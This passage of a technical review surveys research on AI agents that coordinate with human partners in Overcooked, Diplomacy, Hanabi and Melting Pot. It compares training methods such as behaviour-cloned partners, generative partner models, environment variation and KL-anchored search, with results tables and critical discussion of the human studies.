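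The advantage was smaller with people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people adapt. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent kept to one route to the serving counter even when someone stood in the way, and people learned to keep clear, which the held-out clone could not learn to do. In Coordination Ring, the self-play agent kept colliding with people until they gave way, whereas the best response to the clone often followed the person's choice of direction when it carried onions. Tuning may also explain some of the difference, because the team later improved its agents and reran the simulations but not the human study.

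The result also depends on which human partners are included. Carroll and colleagues excluded 41 games in which people made no real effort to cooperate and mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see what would make it fail. With those games included, the advantage over the self-play agent narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). The study is therefore evidence about playing with people who try to cooperate, and it gives little reason to expect the same benefit with other people.

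### Human habits or mere variety

Carroll and colleagues raised a rival explanation. A clone acts more randomly than a fully trained agent, so it leads its partner into more kinds of situations. The best response to the clone may have done well because of this variety, rather than because the clone resembled people.

They thought this unlikely, partly because training in a group, which should also provide variety, had not helped. That argument is weak because each group had only three agents, all learning to score highly together.

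Their other argument uses planners, which compute what to do from any situation and so aren't affected by poor coverage. In the two kitchens where planning was feasible, the planner that assumed a near-perfect partner did much worse with the held-out clone than a planner with an exact model of that clone. This is good evidence that an accurate model of the partner helps. But a planner that modeled its partner as the training clone got stuck in loops and scored far lower, even though both clones came from the same pool of players. To keep planning feasible, the team had made the clones always take their most likely action, so a planner with a slightly wrong model could repeat the same failed plan until the game ended.

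Fictitious Co-Play later gave the rival explanation some support, because agents that practised with artificial partners of varied skill did better than agents that practised with a model trained to imitate humans. Carroll and colleagues had suggested adding many human models to the group of training partners to cover the range of human behaviour. They also thought that self-play might work better if a single agent had to cope with arbitrary kitchens, and that an agent could work out during a game which human model fitted its partner. Other teams have since tried versions of all three ideas.

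### Generating partners from recordings

An ordinary clone blends its demonstrators' habits, even when those habits conflict. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced GAMMA, a method that replaces the clone with a model that can imitate many distinct players.

The model has two parts. An encoder $q$ reads a recorded game $\tau$ and summarises one player's style in a code $z$ of 16 numbers. A decoder $p$ then predicts each of that player's actions $a_t$ from the code and the game so far. Training maximises

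$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid\tau)}\left[\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid z, \tau_{0..t-1})\right] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(q(z\mid\tau)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second keeps the codes close to a standard bell curve, and $\beta$ sets its weight. A code drawn at random from that curve should then produce a believable player, possibly one who mixes the habits of several recorded players. In every practice game, the program draws a new code and the decoder uses it to play the partner. The agent being trained learns to score well with this partner through reinforcement learning rather than by imitating anyone.

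GAMMA can learn from human games or from games between artificial agents. Human-adaptive GAMMA uses both, first training the model on 100,000 games between artificial agents and then fine-tuning it on the human games. It also encodes the human games, averages their codes into $\bar z$, and samples practice partners from a normal distribution centred on $\bar z$, so the agent practises mostly with human-like partners.

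Liang and colleagues tested nine agents with 80 people in 60-second games. They used two kitchens, Counter Circuit and a harder version called Multi-strategy Counter, where cooks can make onion or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. The human data consisted of 15 long games in the first kitchen and 38 shorter ones in the second.

Three of the agents practised directly with artificial populations, each produced by a different method. The first was Fictitious Co-Play. The second was MEP (Maximum Entropy Population), which rewards members of the population for behaving differently from each other. The third was CoMeDi, which selects for partners that play well with copies of themselves but badly with one another. The table gives the average scores with people.

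| Practice partners | Human data | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play population | No | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| GAMMA model of that population | No | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi population | No | 56.9 | 27.1 |
| GAMMA model of that population | No | 72.2 | 34.7 |
| MEP population | No | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| GAMMA model of that population | No | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Clone of human players | Yes | 53.5 | 85.3 |
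| GAMMA model of human players | Yes | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| Human-adaptive GAMMA (MEP and human games) | Yes | 91.1 | 93.1 |

In Counter Circuit, the best response to the human clone scored below the agents trained with the CoMeDi and MEP populations. In the harder kitchen, it beat all three population-trained agents by at least 21 points. Liang and colleagues conclude that human data is especially useful in complex settings. One reason is that artificial partners in these settings can miss an entire strategy that a human demonstration could reveal. For example, the CoMeDi population never learned to use tomatoes, so the GAMMA model trained on its games didn't either.

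Comparing the rows for the last GAMMA model of the MEP population and human-adaptive GAMMA isolates the value of human data better, because both start from the same artificial partners and only the latter uses human games. The human games added 10.0 points in Counter Circuit and 4.8 in the harder kitchen, so by this comparison they helped less in the more complex task. In the harder kitchen, the GAMMA model of the MEP population also matched the human clone as a source of practice partners, without using any human data. Human games seem to have helped most where the artificial partners were poor, and complexity matters mainly because it makes good artificial partners harder to create.

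Small differences in the table may be due to chance, because the published margins of error, about one to three points, are probably too narrow. Some p-values are far smaller than one game per participant could produce, which suggests that the researchers treated several measurements from the same game as independent.

The scores also conflict with those of Strouse and colleagues, whose Fictitious Co-Play agent outscored an agent trained as a best response to a human clone. In Counter Circuit, Liang and colleagues found that training with the clone led to scores about twice as high as training with the Fictitious Co-Play population. They trained 8 self-play agents for the population instead of 32, but Strouse and colleagues had used only 4 and their agent still played well with a clone of human players. The ranking of the two methods may therefore depend on details of how each team trained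 its agents.

Participants' ratings mostly followed the scores. In the harder kitchen, however, people rated the agent trained with the GAMMA model of human players above the best response to the clone, even though the GAMMA agent scored 7.7 points less. One participant noticed that an agent started putting onions on the counter after the participant had done so. About half the participants were new to Overcooked, and their scores rose as they played more games. The random order of agents should have kept this improvement from favouring any one agent.

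### Many kitchens and no demonstrators

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, varied the kitchen rather than the partner. Their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), uses no demonstrations or population of partners.

A program takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens and places the pots, onions, plates and serving counters at random, but ensures that the cooks can still make soup. It may also rotate the room 90 degrees. This can produce up to $1.16 \times 10^{17}$ kitchens. An agent then plays with a copy of itself for three billion steps in a stream of these kitchens, excluding the five originals. The agent needs a memory of the game so far, because versions without one failed to learn.

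Jha and colleagues illustrate why this might help with new partners, using a game where two players must go to different goal squares. In a fixed room, a self-play pair can settle on a rule such as "red goes up and blue goes down", which fails when a new partner follows the opposite rule. If the starting points and goals move in every game, that rule stops working, and the agent has to watch where its partner is heading. CEC agents had not seen the fixed room before, but they scored 0.93 there with new partners, where a perfect response would earn 0.955.

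Jha and colleagues recruited 80 people, half of whom played in Coordination Ring and half in Counter Circuit. CEC agents had not trained in these kitchens, while the main agents they were compared with had trained only in them. CEC still outscored Fictitious Co-Play (p < 0.001), but it scored lower than E3T, a self-play method in which the training partner acts partly at random and the agent learns to predict its moves.

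People nevertheless preferred CEC. They found it the most adaptable and least frustrating agent, and it collided with them the least. They also rated a version with 100 million extra steps of practice in the test kitchen significantly better than E3T (p < 0.01). Jha and colleagues suggest that CEC loses points because it adapts to people even when they play badly. An agent that works around a slow partner may deliver more soup, but the partner may not see that as cooperation.

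Fictitious Co-Play and E3T agents trained in one kitchen scored zero in 100 newly generated kitchens when paired with new partners trained by the same method. Carroll and colleagues had also trained a separate clone and agent for every kitchen, so their approach would probably require new demonstrations for each new kitchen. Jha and colleagues showed that an agent can cooperate fairly well with people without demonstrations, but they didn't include an agent trained on human data, so their study doesn't show whether demonstrations would have improved cooperation further.

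### When many environments are not enough

Zhang and colleagues found a game in which self-play over many environments still leaves an agent dependent on its partner. Two players search for food on a grid with two goal squares and earn a reward only when both reach the same goal and stay there. During training, the goals appear in different places.

CEC agents coped well with new goal locations when their partner was familiar. Their score dropped with a new partner. When both the partner and the locations were new, they scored about half as much as agents trained by the method Zhang and colleagues propose.

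Varying the environment removes conventions that depend on a particular layout, but not arbitrary ones that work in every layout. "Red goes up" is removed because it fails when the goals are side by side. "Go to the upper goal" may persist because it works wherever the goals are, so moving them gives a pair no reason to abandon it, even though it fails with a partner who always goes to the lower goal.

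Jha and colleagues found a similar problem when they made their own game more ambiguous. They added a second pair of goals in another colour, so the players had to agree on a colour as well as on who went where. The score of CEC agents with new partners fell from 0.93 to 0.40, which was still better than the 0.25 of agents trained with a population and the 0.08 of ordinary self-play agents.

Zhang and colleagues' method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), varies both the partner and the environment. It first trains six agents separately by self-play in many kitchens and keeps checkpoints of each, as Fictitious Co-Play does. These become the practice partners for a new agent, which also trains in many kitchens. If $J_m(\pi,p)$ is the score of agent $\pi$ with partner $p$ in kitchen $m$, the new agent maximises

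$$\mathbb{E}_{m,p}\left[J_m(\pi,p)\right] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log P(s_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $z_t$ is the agent's memory of the game so far and $a_t$ is its own action. The second term penalises the agent for failing to predict the next situation $s_{t+1}$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The next situation depends partly on the partner's move, so the agent has to anticipate that move to predict well.

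This prediction task may be why the combination worked. Jha and colleagues had earlier tried to vary the partners in CEC by adding E3T's partly random partner. Their agents' average score with new partners in the five original kitchens fell from 130.5 to 28.2, which they attributed to the extra noise in training. When Zhang and colleagues removed the prediction task from CECP, it did clearly worse with new artificial partners.

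In the human study, 73 people each played six 200-step games, one with each of six agents, in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. CECP averaged significantly more points across the two kitchens than CEC and the four methods that train in a single kitchen. People also rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. CECP predicted their movements better than chance, and its predictions were more accurate in games with higher scores. Good prediction may have helped the team, or skilled people may be easier to predict, as Zhang and colleagues suggest.

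Within a given kitchen, CECP's partners were about as varied as Fictitious Co-Play's and less varied than CoMeDi's. On a measure of how differently the members of a population act in the same situation, they averaged 0.299 over the five original kitchens, compared with 0.309 for Fictitious Co-Play and 0.429 for CoMeDi. Greater variety of partners within a kitchen therefore can't explain CECP's lead. The human study didn't include a version without the prediction task, so it can't separate the effect of prediction from that of practising with several partners in many kitchens.

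### Harder partners and changing partners

A generative model can produce endless practice partners, but many of them will be easy for an agent that has already learned to handle similar ones. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, use a second program, the adversary, to search a GAMMA model for partners that expose the agent's weaknesses. Their method is called GOAT. The adversary looks for the partner $p$ with the largest

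$$J(p,p) - J(\pi,p)$$

which is the partner's score with its own copy minus its score with the agent $\pi$. A partner who earns 100 points with a copy and 60 with the agent is worth practising with. One who stands in a corner all game earns nothing with a copy, so the difference can't be positive. When Chaudhary and colleagues told the adversary simply to minimise the team's score, it did choose partners who stood in a corner. The adversary also can't teach partners to sabotage the agent, because it may only choose among the players that the model already produces.

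Chaudhary and colleagues compared GOAT with five other agents in a study with 40 people. In the Multi-strategy Counter kitchen, GOAT scored 38% more than the previous best method, a GAMMA agent trained on the MEP population. In Counter Circuit, it was not significantly better than that agent or one trained directly with the MEP population, perhaps because all three were near the maximum score. GOAT used no human data, but in both kitchens it did better than an agent trained to play with a model that imitates humans. The study didn't include human-adaptive GAMMA, the strongest earlier method that used human data.

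*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) turns to the possibility that a partner changes strategy during a game. Its method, TALENTS, trains a generative model on games between artificial agents and sorts the codes into $K$ clusters, each of which represents a strategy. A new agent then learns how to respond to each cluster. When it meets a stranger, every cluster predicts the stranger's next action, and the agent follows the cluster with the highest weight. If cluster $c$ gave probability $p_c$ to the action the stranger actually took, its new weight is

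$$w_c' = (1-\alpha)\,\frac{w_c\, p_c^{\,\eta}}{\sum_j w_j\, p_j^{\,\eta}} + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

The fraction increases the weight of clusters that predict well, and $\eta$ sets how fast. The last term gives every cluster a small share of the weight, so none is ever ruled out.

Suppose there are 11 clusters, and the one that matches the partner's current strategy gives the partner's moves a probability of 50% while the others give them 10%. After 100 steps, the partner switches to another strategy. Without the last term, the agent needs another 100 steps before it has as much evidence for the new strategy as for the old one. With $\eta = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.4$, it needs two steps.

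The researchers tested this by replacing an artificial partner halfway through a game. TALENTS adjusted to the replacement, while a version without the last term kept its old belief and scored less in the second half. In the human study, 119 people each played three four-minute games, with no mid-game replacement. TALENTS scored significantly higher than a GAMMA agent and an agent trained as a best response to a population of artificial partners. People also trusted TALENTS more than the best-response agent and found the teamwork more fluent. Judging by the reported test statistics, the score comparison seems to have included about 86 participants after exclusions, and the ratings about 64.

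TALENTS has trouble with weak partners in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can deliver a soup alone. When it trained on a Fictitious Co-Play population, it averaged 34 points there with new artificial partners, compared with 56 for an agent that practised directly with that population. Many of the generated partners were too unskilled to complete a soup, so the agent rarely earned a reward to learn from.

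### What the human recordings contribute

The best-supported use of demonstrations in these studies is to build practice partners. Agents trained with a clone made from about eight human games did better with people than agents trained by self-play, and adding human games improved a generative model already trained on 100,000 artificial ones. But human data is not essential. GOAT did better than the best response to a human clone, and CECP and TALENTS trained without any human games. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* used human demonstrations to build test partners, and its agents, which trained with deliberately restricted artificial partners, also worked well with 40 people. Researchers now often test agents with recordings that Carroll and colleagues collected mainly for training.

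None of these studies settles whether human partners in training help because they are human. A direct test would compare a human clone with an artificial partner that is just as skilled and unpredictable but has different habits. If agents trained with either did equally well with people, variety would be the better explanation.

Agents that copy human demonstrators are also largely untested with people in this game. Participants in the CooT study played with a plain clone, but it copied artificial specialists. In all the studies described here, the agents that used human recordings practised with a model of the demonstrators instead of copying them. Their success therefore doesn't show that a clone of two people who cooperate well would cooperate with a third person.

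The effect of demonstrator quality is also untested. Carroll and colleagues removed the worst pairs, but nobody compared practice partners built from the best pairs with partners built from all pairs. Better demonstrators could make worse practice partners, since an agent that has practised only with excellent cooks may be unprepared for beginners, who made up about half of Liang and colleagues' participants. Finally, every human clone and generative model here learned from at most a few dozen human games per kitchen, so a poor result for human demonstrations may reflect the small amount of data.

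## Learning from large records of human play in Hanabi and Diplomacy

The Overcooked agents trained on human recordings had at most a few dozen games per kitchen. Gaming websites hold much larger records of Hanabi and Diplomacy, in some cases more than 100,000 games. Both games also depend heavily on conventions.

### Diplomacy without human records

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. On each turn, DORA considers a set of promising orders for every player, estimates how good the resulting positions would be, and looks for an equilibrium among those orders.

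DORA's first test was a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. It played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. It won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% of the points as France, the harder side. In this version one player's gain is the other's loss, so an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent.

Seven-player Diplomacy offers no such safety, because players need each other's help. An order to support an attack works only if it matches the attack exactly. Suppose two allies, one north of a city and one south of it, can take the city if either attacks with the other's support. If they follow different customs about who attacks, both may attack and neither will have support.

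In Diplomacy, Bakhtin and colleagues placed one agent among six copies of another, often SearchBot, an earlier agent that searches one turn ahead using a model of human play. Seven equally good players would average 14.3% of the points each.

| Single agent | Six other players | Single agent's average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
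| Self-play agent that started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play agent that started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

SearchBot did even worse among six DORAs, so DORA is not simply weak. DORA also did badly among agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so each training run seems to have developed its own habits. The agent that started from human games drew its candidate orders from a fixed model of human play during training. It did very well among human-like players but almost as badly as the other agents among DORAs. It had learned the habits of one population from the human records rather than a general ability to cooperate.

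An agent's playing strength can partly make up for habits that don't suit the other players. In games with six agents trained only to imitate human players, DORA scored 22.8%, well above an equal share of about 14.3%, but SearchBot scored 49.4%.

### How the anchor works

An anchored agent maximises its expected score minus $\lambda$ times its divergence from a clone of human players. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* introduced the version used in both games. If $Q(a)$ is the score that the agent expects from action $a$, and $\tau(a)$ is the clone's probability for that action, the agent's own probabilities $\pi(a)$ follow the rule

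$$\pi(a) \;\propto\; \tau(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

Suppose people in a certain Diplomacy position support their neighbour 95% of the time and hold still 5% of the time. Supporting has an expected score of 0.20 and holding 0.22. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the agent holds 6% of the time, almost as rarely as people do. With $\lambda = 0.01$, it holds 28% of the time.

More generally, an unusual action $b$ becomes more likely than a common action $a$ only if

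$$Q(b) - Q(a) \;>\; \lambda \log\frac{\tau(a)}{\tau(b)}$$

If people choose $b$ a million times less often than $a$, the required gain is 1.38 at $\lambda = 0.1$. That is more than the highest possible score of 1, so the agent will never favour $b$. At $\lambda = 0.0001$, a gain of 0.0014 is enough.

The formula is especially useful for conventions. When two actions have the same expected score, the exponential factors cancel and $\pi$ equals $\tau$ for any positive $\lambda$. Even with a weak anchor, the agent therefore makes arbitrary choices the way people do, but it can still depart from human play when that improves its expected score.

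Starting from human play without an anchor works less well. In their later paper, Bakhtin and colleagues retrained an agent that began with a human model and then learned by ordinary self-play. It became worse at predicting human moves as training went on. In a mixed population of artificial agents it scored 15%, while two anchored agents scored 28% and 29%. An anchor penalizes departures from the human policy but still allows them, so it is less restrictive than permanently fixing a player's behaviour, which Lerer and Peysakhovich had warned against.

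### The Diplodocus tournament

The two anchored agents, Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High, assume that each of the other players could be any of several types, which differ in how readily they depart from the clone for a better score. When choosing orders, the agents assume that each player's $\lambda$ could be 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, but they use 0.0001 themselves. On the first turn they use 0.01, which produces more varied and human-like openings. The two agents differ in the lowest $\lambda$ used in training, which was 0.0001 for Diplodocus-Low and 0.01 for Diplodocus-High.

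Bakhtin and colleagues then ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts, recruited through Diplomacy mailing lists and the website webdiplomacy.net. Each game had six people and one agent. The people knew an agent was present, but not which player it was. They received hourly pay rather than prizes, which gave them less reason to collude. The ranks below are for the 43 participants, human or artificial, who played at least five games.

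| Agent | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| Best response to a clone | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is almost three times its standard error, so the human records very probably helped. The tournament alone can't show that Diplodocus is better than a best response to a clone, or better than the strongest human players. In games among artificial agents, which Bakhtin and colleagues could run in much larger numbers, the best response to a clone scored 18%, at least ten points below both versions of Diplodocus.

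A high score in Diplomacy doesn't necessarily mean that an agent cooperates well, because players can also win points by betraying allies. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore asked three expert players to review seven games by each agent, without telling them which agent was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with. One expert observed that DORA misjudged what people would do and didn't allow for vindictiveness. They also found that the best response to a clone offered support to every neighbour at once, which made its signals meaningless. But the experts disagreed sharply about the details, with two rating Diplodocus-Low's cooperation as good or fairly good and the third calling it poor.

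### Different groups, different hints

Hanabi players have no conflict of interest, and conventions matter even more than in Diplomacy. A hint can only name a colour or a number, so most of its meaning comes from what the players take it to imply.

Under the H-group conventions of hanab.live, some hints mean "play this card" and others mean "save this card", depending partly on whether the hint points to the card that the partner would discard next. If an expert points out a 5 so that the partner will keep it, a partner who takes every hint as an invitation to play will play the card too early, and the team will lose one of its three lives. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (2023) describes two hint strategies that are common among people. In its experiments, people coordinated much better with an agent when they knew which instruction it had learned from.

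The two largest sets of records used in this research come from different populations. One contains about 240,000 unfiltered two-player games from the website BoardGameArena, with an average score of 15.88. The other is the hanab.live collection of H-group games, with a two-player average of 23.09. Online records can also overstate how well people play, since *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) notes that players often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach.

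### An agent trained on players of mixed skill

In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the BoardGameArena games to build piKL3, an agent that uses anchoring at three points.

The researchers first trained a clone to imitate the human players. It scored 19.72 when paired with a copy of itself, but an average of everyone's play is a poor model of strong players. They therefore ran an anchored search on top of the clone, with $\lambda$ set to around 1, 2, 5 and 10, to generate 250,000 games between human-like players of different strengths. They then trained a new model on these games, with $\lambda$ as an input. When paired with copies of itself, this model scored from 21.81 at the highest $\lambda$ to 22.66 at the lowest.

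Second, they trained a best response to this model and anchored it to the original clone. Without an anchor, a best response may learn strange moves that make the model play better but would confuse a person. Third, during play, the agent searched for a better move but stayed close to its trained policy unless the gain was large. Staying close was meant to prevent disastrous moves in situations that training had not covered.

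Hu and colleagues recruited 56 testers from several websites and chat groups. Each tester played one anonymous game with piKL3, one with an ordinary best response to the clone, and one with a human expert who had played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. A game scored zero if the players lost all three lives.

| Testers' self-rated skill | With a human expert | With a best response to the clone | With piKL3 |
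|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer (2 people) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| Beginner (17) | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Expert (14) | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |
| Everyone (56) | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |

The two agents did about equally well overall, so the experiment doesn't show that the extra anchoring helped. Hu and colleagues expected the anchoring to matter more with strong players. In a second experiment, they had experts alternate between the two agents for up to 20 games, and the experts knew which agent they were playing with. They averaged 22.23 points with piKL3 and 21.21 with the plain best response, and 32% of the piKL3 games were perfect compared with 23% of the others. Both differences could be due to chance (p = 0.097 for the score and 0.058 for perfect games).

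Experts scored higher with both agents in this experiment than in the single games. The two groups of experts were different, which could explain some of the difference, but practice with a known partner may also have helped, because a person who has learned an agent's habits can compensate for conventions the agent lacks.

### Do expert records prepare an agent for beginners?

The results by skill level suggest that even human expertise transfers poorly to weaker partners. Human experts averaged 23 points with each other but 9 with beginners. Across games with beginners and intermediate players, they averaged 12.3 points, while the best response to the clone averaged 17.5, a gap more than twice its standard error.

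The experts probably had trouble partly because they read too much into hints. An agent trained only on expert games would probably do the same, and unlike an expert, it would not be able to notice that its partner is new to the game. This is an inference from how people played, because none of these studies trained an agent on expert records alone and paired it with beginners.

Expert testers, the last group in the table, had the opposite problem. They lost about four points when they played with piKL3 instead of another expert, and six with the best response. Hu and colleagues point out that experts share a few well-known sets of conventions and mostly play on sites other than BoardGameArena. So the agents transferred well to unfamiliar people who resembled the recorded players, but less well to people whose conventions were rare in the records, even though the records covered 240,000 games.

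Artificial partners can also differ in how well they prepare an agent to play with others. In *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents*, Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020) trained learning agents with rule-based partners inspired by human play. Most of the agents played well only with partners they had trained with, but training with one of the rule-based partners produced a much more general policy.

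### The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge

The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge tests agents with proxy partners, models that stand in for human players from the other population, the H-group. Dizdarević and colleagues built the proxies from the full hanab.live records but released only 3,079 games to the public, to encourage methods that need little data. The proxies stay on a server, and each entrant registers in advance and gets a single run of 1,000 games with them.

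Building the proxies showed that an agent can know a convention without being able to play well. In three-player games with copies of itself, one clone averaged only 7.19 points. With two proxies, the same clone averaged 18.92, so it understood the conventions but couldn't cope with the situations its own mistakes created. Anchored self-play fixed this. On average, the three-player clones scored zero in 71% of their games with copies of themselves, and the proxies did so in about 0.3%. When Dizdarević and colleagues removed the anchor, the resulting agent averaged 6.93 points with two proxies. It had not finished learning, so part of its low score reflects weak play rather than conventions that differed from the proxies'.

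The table shows average scores with the proxies. The agents with access to "public" records used only the released games.

| Agent | Human records | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to a clone | Full | 22.6 | 18.8 |
| Off-Belief Learning | None | 21.0 | Not tested |
| Best response to a clone | Public | 19.4 | 11.9 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| Other-play | None | 13.9 | 12.9 |
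| Anchored self-play | Public | 12.8 | 14.0 |
| Ordinary self-play | None | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| Clone | Public | 2.1 | 3.3 |

Off-Belief Learning trains an agent to act on what hints and moves literally reveal, without assuming any convention. In two-player games, it beat every method that used only the public records. A best response to a clone trained on the full records did better than Off-Belief Learning. Large records of the right population therefore help more than a good method without data, but a small set may help less.

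Predicting a person's moves is clearly a different skill from playing well with that person. The plain clone was the best of these agents at predicting human moves when it had the same public data, yet it had the lowest scores. The best response to that clone was among the worst at predicting human moves, but it scored 17 points more than the clone in two-player games.

The public games may also be a poor guide to recovering from trouble. Their lowest score is 13, so they include no game in which the team lost all its points. Such losses can sharply lower an agent's average score. Other-play's median score with the two-player proxies was 19, but its average was 13.9 because many games ended very badly.

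Dizdarević and colleagues argue that the H-group conventions are a large set of techniques that players combine in their own ways, so the proxies don't represent a single style. But proxies with different designs also coordinated well with each other. A high score in the challenge is therefore evidence of transfer to new members of the H-group community, but not of transfer to casual players. This evidence is indirect because the proxies have not yet played with people.

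### Language models at the Hanabi table

A language model can learn a convention from a description instead of game records. Dizdarević and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 the state of the game in words, with no special training. In 100 two-player games with the proxies, it averaged 5.4 points, or 9.9 when the prompt also described the H-group conventions. In three-player games, the description barely changed the score, but the model scored 14.6, higher than all the agents trained on the public records.

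*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models at Hanabi, mostly in teams made up of copies of the same model. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points when the program worked out what each player could deduce about the cards. Experienced people score roughly 18 to 23. The teams kept their points after losing all their lives, so their scores are higher than they would be in the challenge. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well score higher.

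Ramesh and colleagues also tested mixed teams of two language models, Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini, which had to keep track of the game themselves. Teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points, and teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini and one or more copies of o4-mini scored in between, unlike the separately trained DORA agents, which did badly together. This suggests that the two language models' conventions did not seriously conflict, but it is only one pairing.

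The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on games by stronger models. Imitating those games raised its Hanabi score by about 21%. Reinforcement learning with ratings for every available move raised it by 156%, from about 4.8 points to 12.3. The model trained with reinforcement learning also improved at a different cooperative game, in which ten players must make guesses that add up to a hidden number without seeing each other's guesses. Its success rate rose from 61% before training to about 72%. The Hanabi scores come from teams of copies of the same model, so they don't measure whether training improved cooperation with unfamiliar partners.

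### When people dislike a partner that scores well

People may not want to keep playing with an agent even when they score well with it. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play three games with an other-play agent and three with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules. The scores didn't differ significantly (p = 0.71), but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more and found it easier to understand, and they generally viewed the other-play agent negatively. Most participants rated themselves as fairly experienced, and scores rose over the session as people got used to their partners.

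Neither agent had learned from human games, so the study can't support the conclusion that people want partners with human habits, or that human records would supply those habits. The preference also seems fragile. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with more agents and 241 people, who rated SmartBot and the other-play agent about equally. A team's score still only weakly predicted how people rated their partner. Agents trained with Off-Belief Learning, which uses no human records, were among the most popular.

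## Contests and hidden partners where interests conflict

A bad partner in Hanabi loses points along with everyone else. In a mixed-motive game, a partner can gain by leaving the work to others, so an agent that cooperates with everyone may do worse among strangers than a selfish one. Melting Pot has many tests with such partners.

### Familiar places, unfamiliar players

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) built most of the tests in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* from two parts. The substrate is the physical side of a game, such as its map, objects and rules. The background population is a set of pre-trained bots that act as some of the players. Researchers can train their own agents in the substrate without limit, but these agents meet the bots only in the test. A drop in score should therefore come from the unfamiliar players rather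 than an unfamiliar environment.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) places the agents under test, called focal players, in games with bots. Focal players are the majority in a resident test and the minority in a visitor test. In the seven-player game Clean Up, players earn a point for each apple they eat, but apples stop growing unless someone leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river. In one resident test, four focal players have to keep cleaning even though the three bots eat some of the apples and never clean. In one visitor test, three focal players join four bots that clean most of the time and rarely eat, so the visitors score best if they only eat.

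Visitor tests can also show whether newcomers accept a local convention that doesn't suit them. In a berry-growing game, berries of a given colour ripen faster the more of that colour there are. Four visitors who prefer red berries join twelve bots that plant green ones. The visitors are too few to change this, so they have to go along with green.

Leibo and colleagues also ran tests without bots, in which every player was a copy of the same agent. In a chemistry game, one algorithm's agents did well as a group but badly when each played only with copies of itself, because some had specialised and relied on others to do the rest.

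With $m$ focal players, each earning $R_i$, the main score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{focal}} R_i$$

The score excludes the bots' earnings, so a visitor who lives off generous bots can outscore one who helps with the cleaning. A high score therefore shows that an agent does well among strangers, but not necessarily that it cooperates with them.

### Agents rewarded for the group's score

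Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three reinforcement learning algorithms. In the ordinary version, each agent learned to maximise its own reward. In the "prosocial" version, the players shared their rewards during training, so each agent learned to maximise the group's average. The prosocial agents learned to be prosocial from these rewards, not by copying demonstrators.

Overall, the prosocial agents scored lower with strangers than the selfish ones did. This happened in games such as Stag Hunt, in which hunting succeeds only if the partner hunts too, and Bach or Stravinsky, in which both players want to make the same choice but disagree about which. The prosocial versions of two algorithms scored about as well as the selfish versions with their training partners, but closer to random play with strangers. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents had learned only cooperative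 strategies, which defectors could exploit.

More experience with defectors might not have solved this, because tolerating exploitation can maximise a shared reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, a cooperator and a defector earn 5 points together, while two defectors earn 2. An agent that maximises the total would keep cooperating even if it knew its partner would defect.

Clean Up was an exception, because only the prosocial agents did significantly better there than agents that moved at random. To estimate the highest possible score, Leibo and colleagues trained selfish agents directly with the test bots, but even these agents failed in Clean Up. A shared reward seems to help when some agents have to do work that brings them no individual reward.

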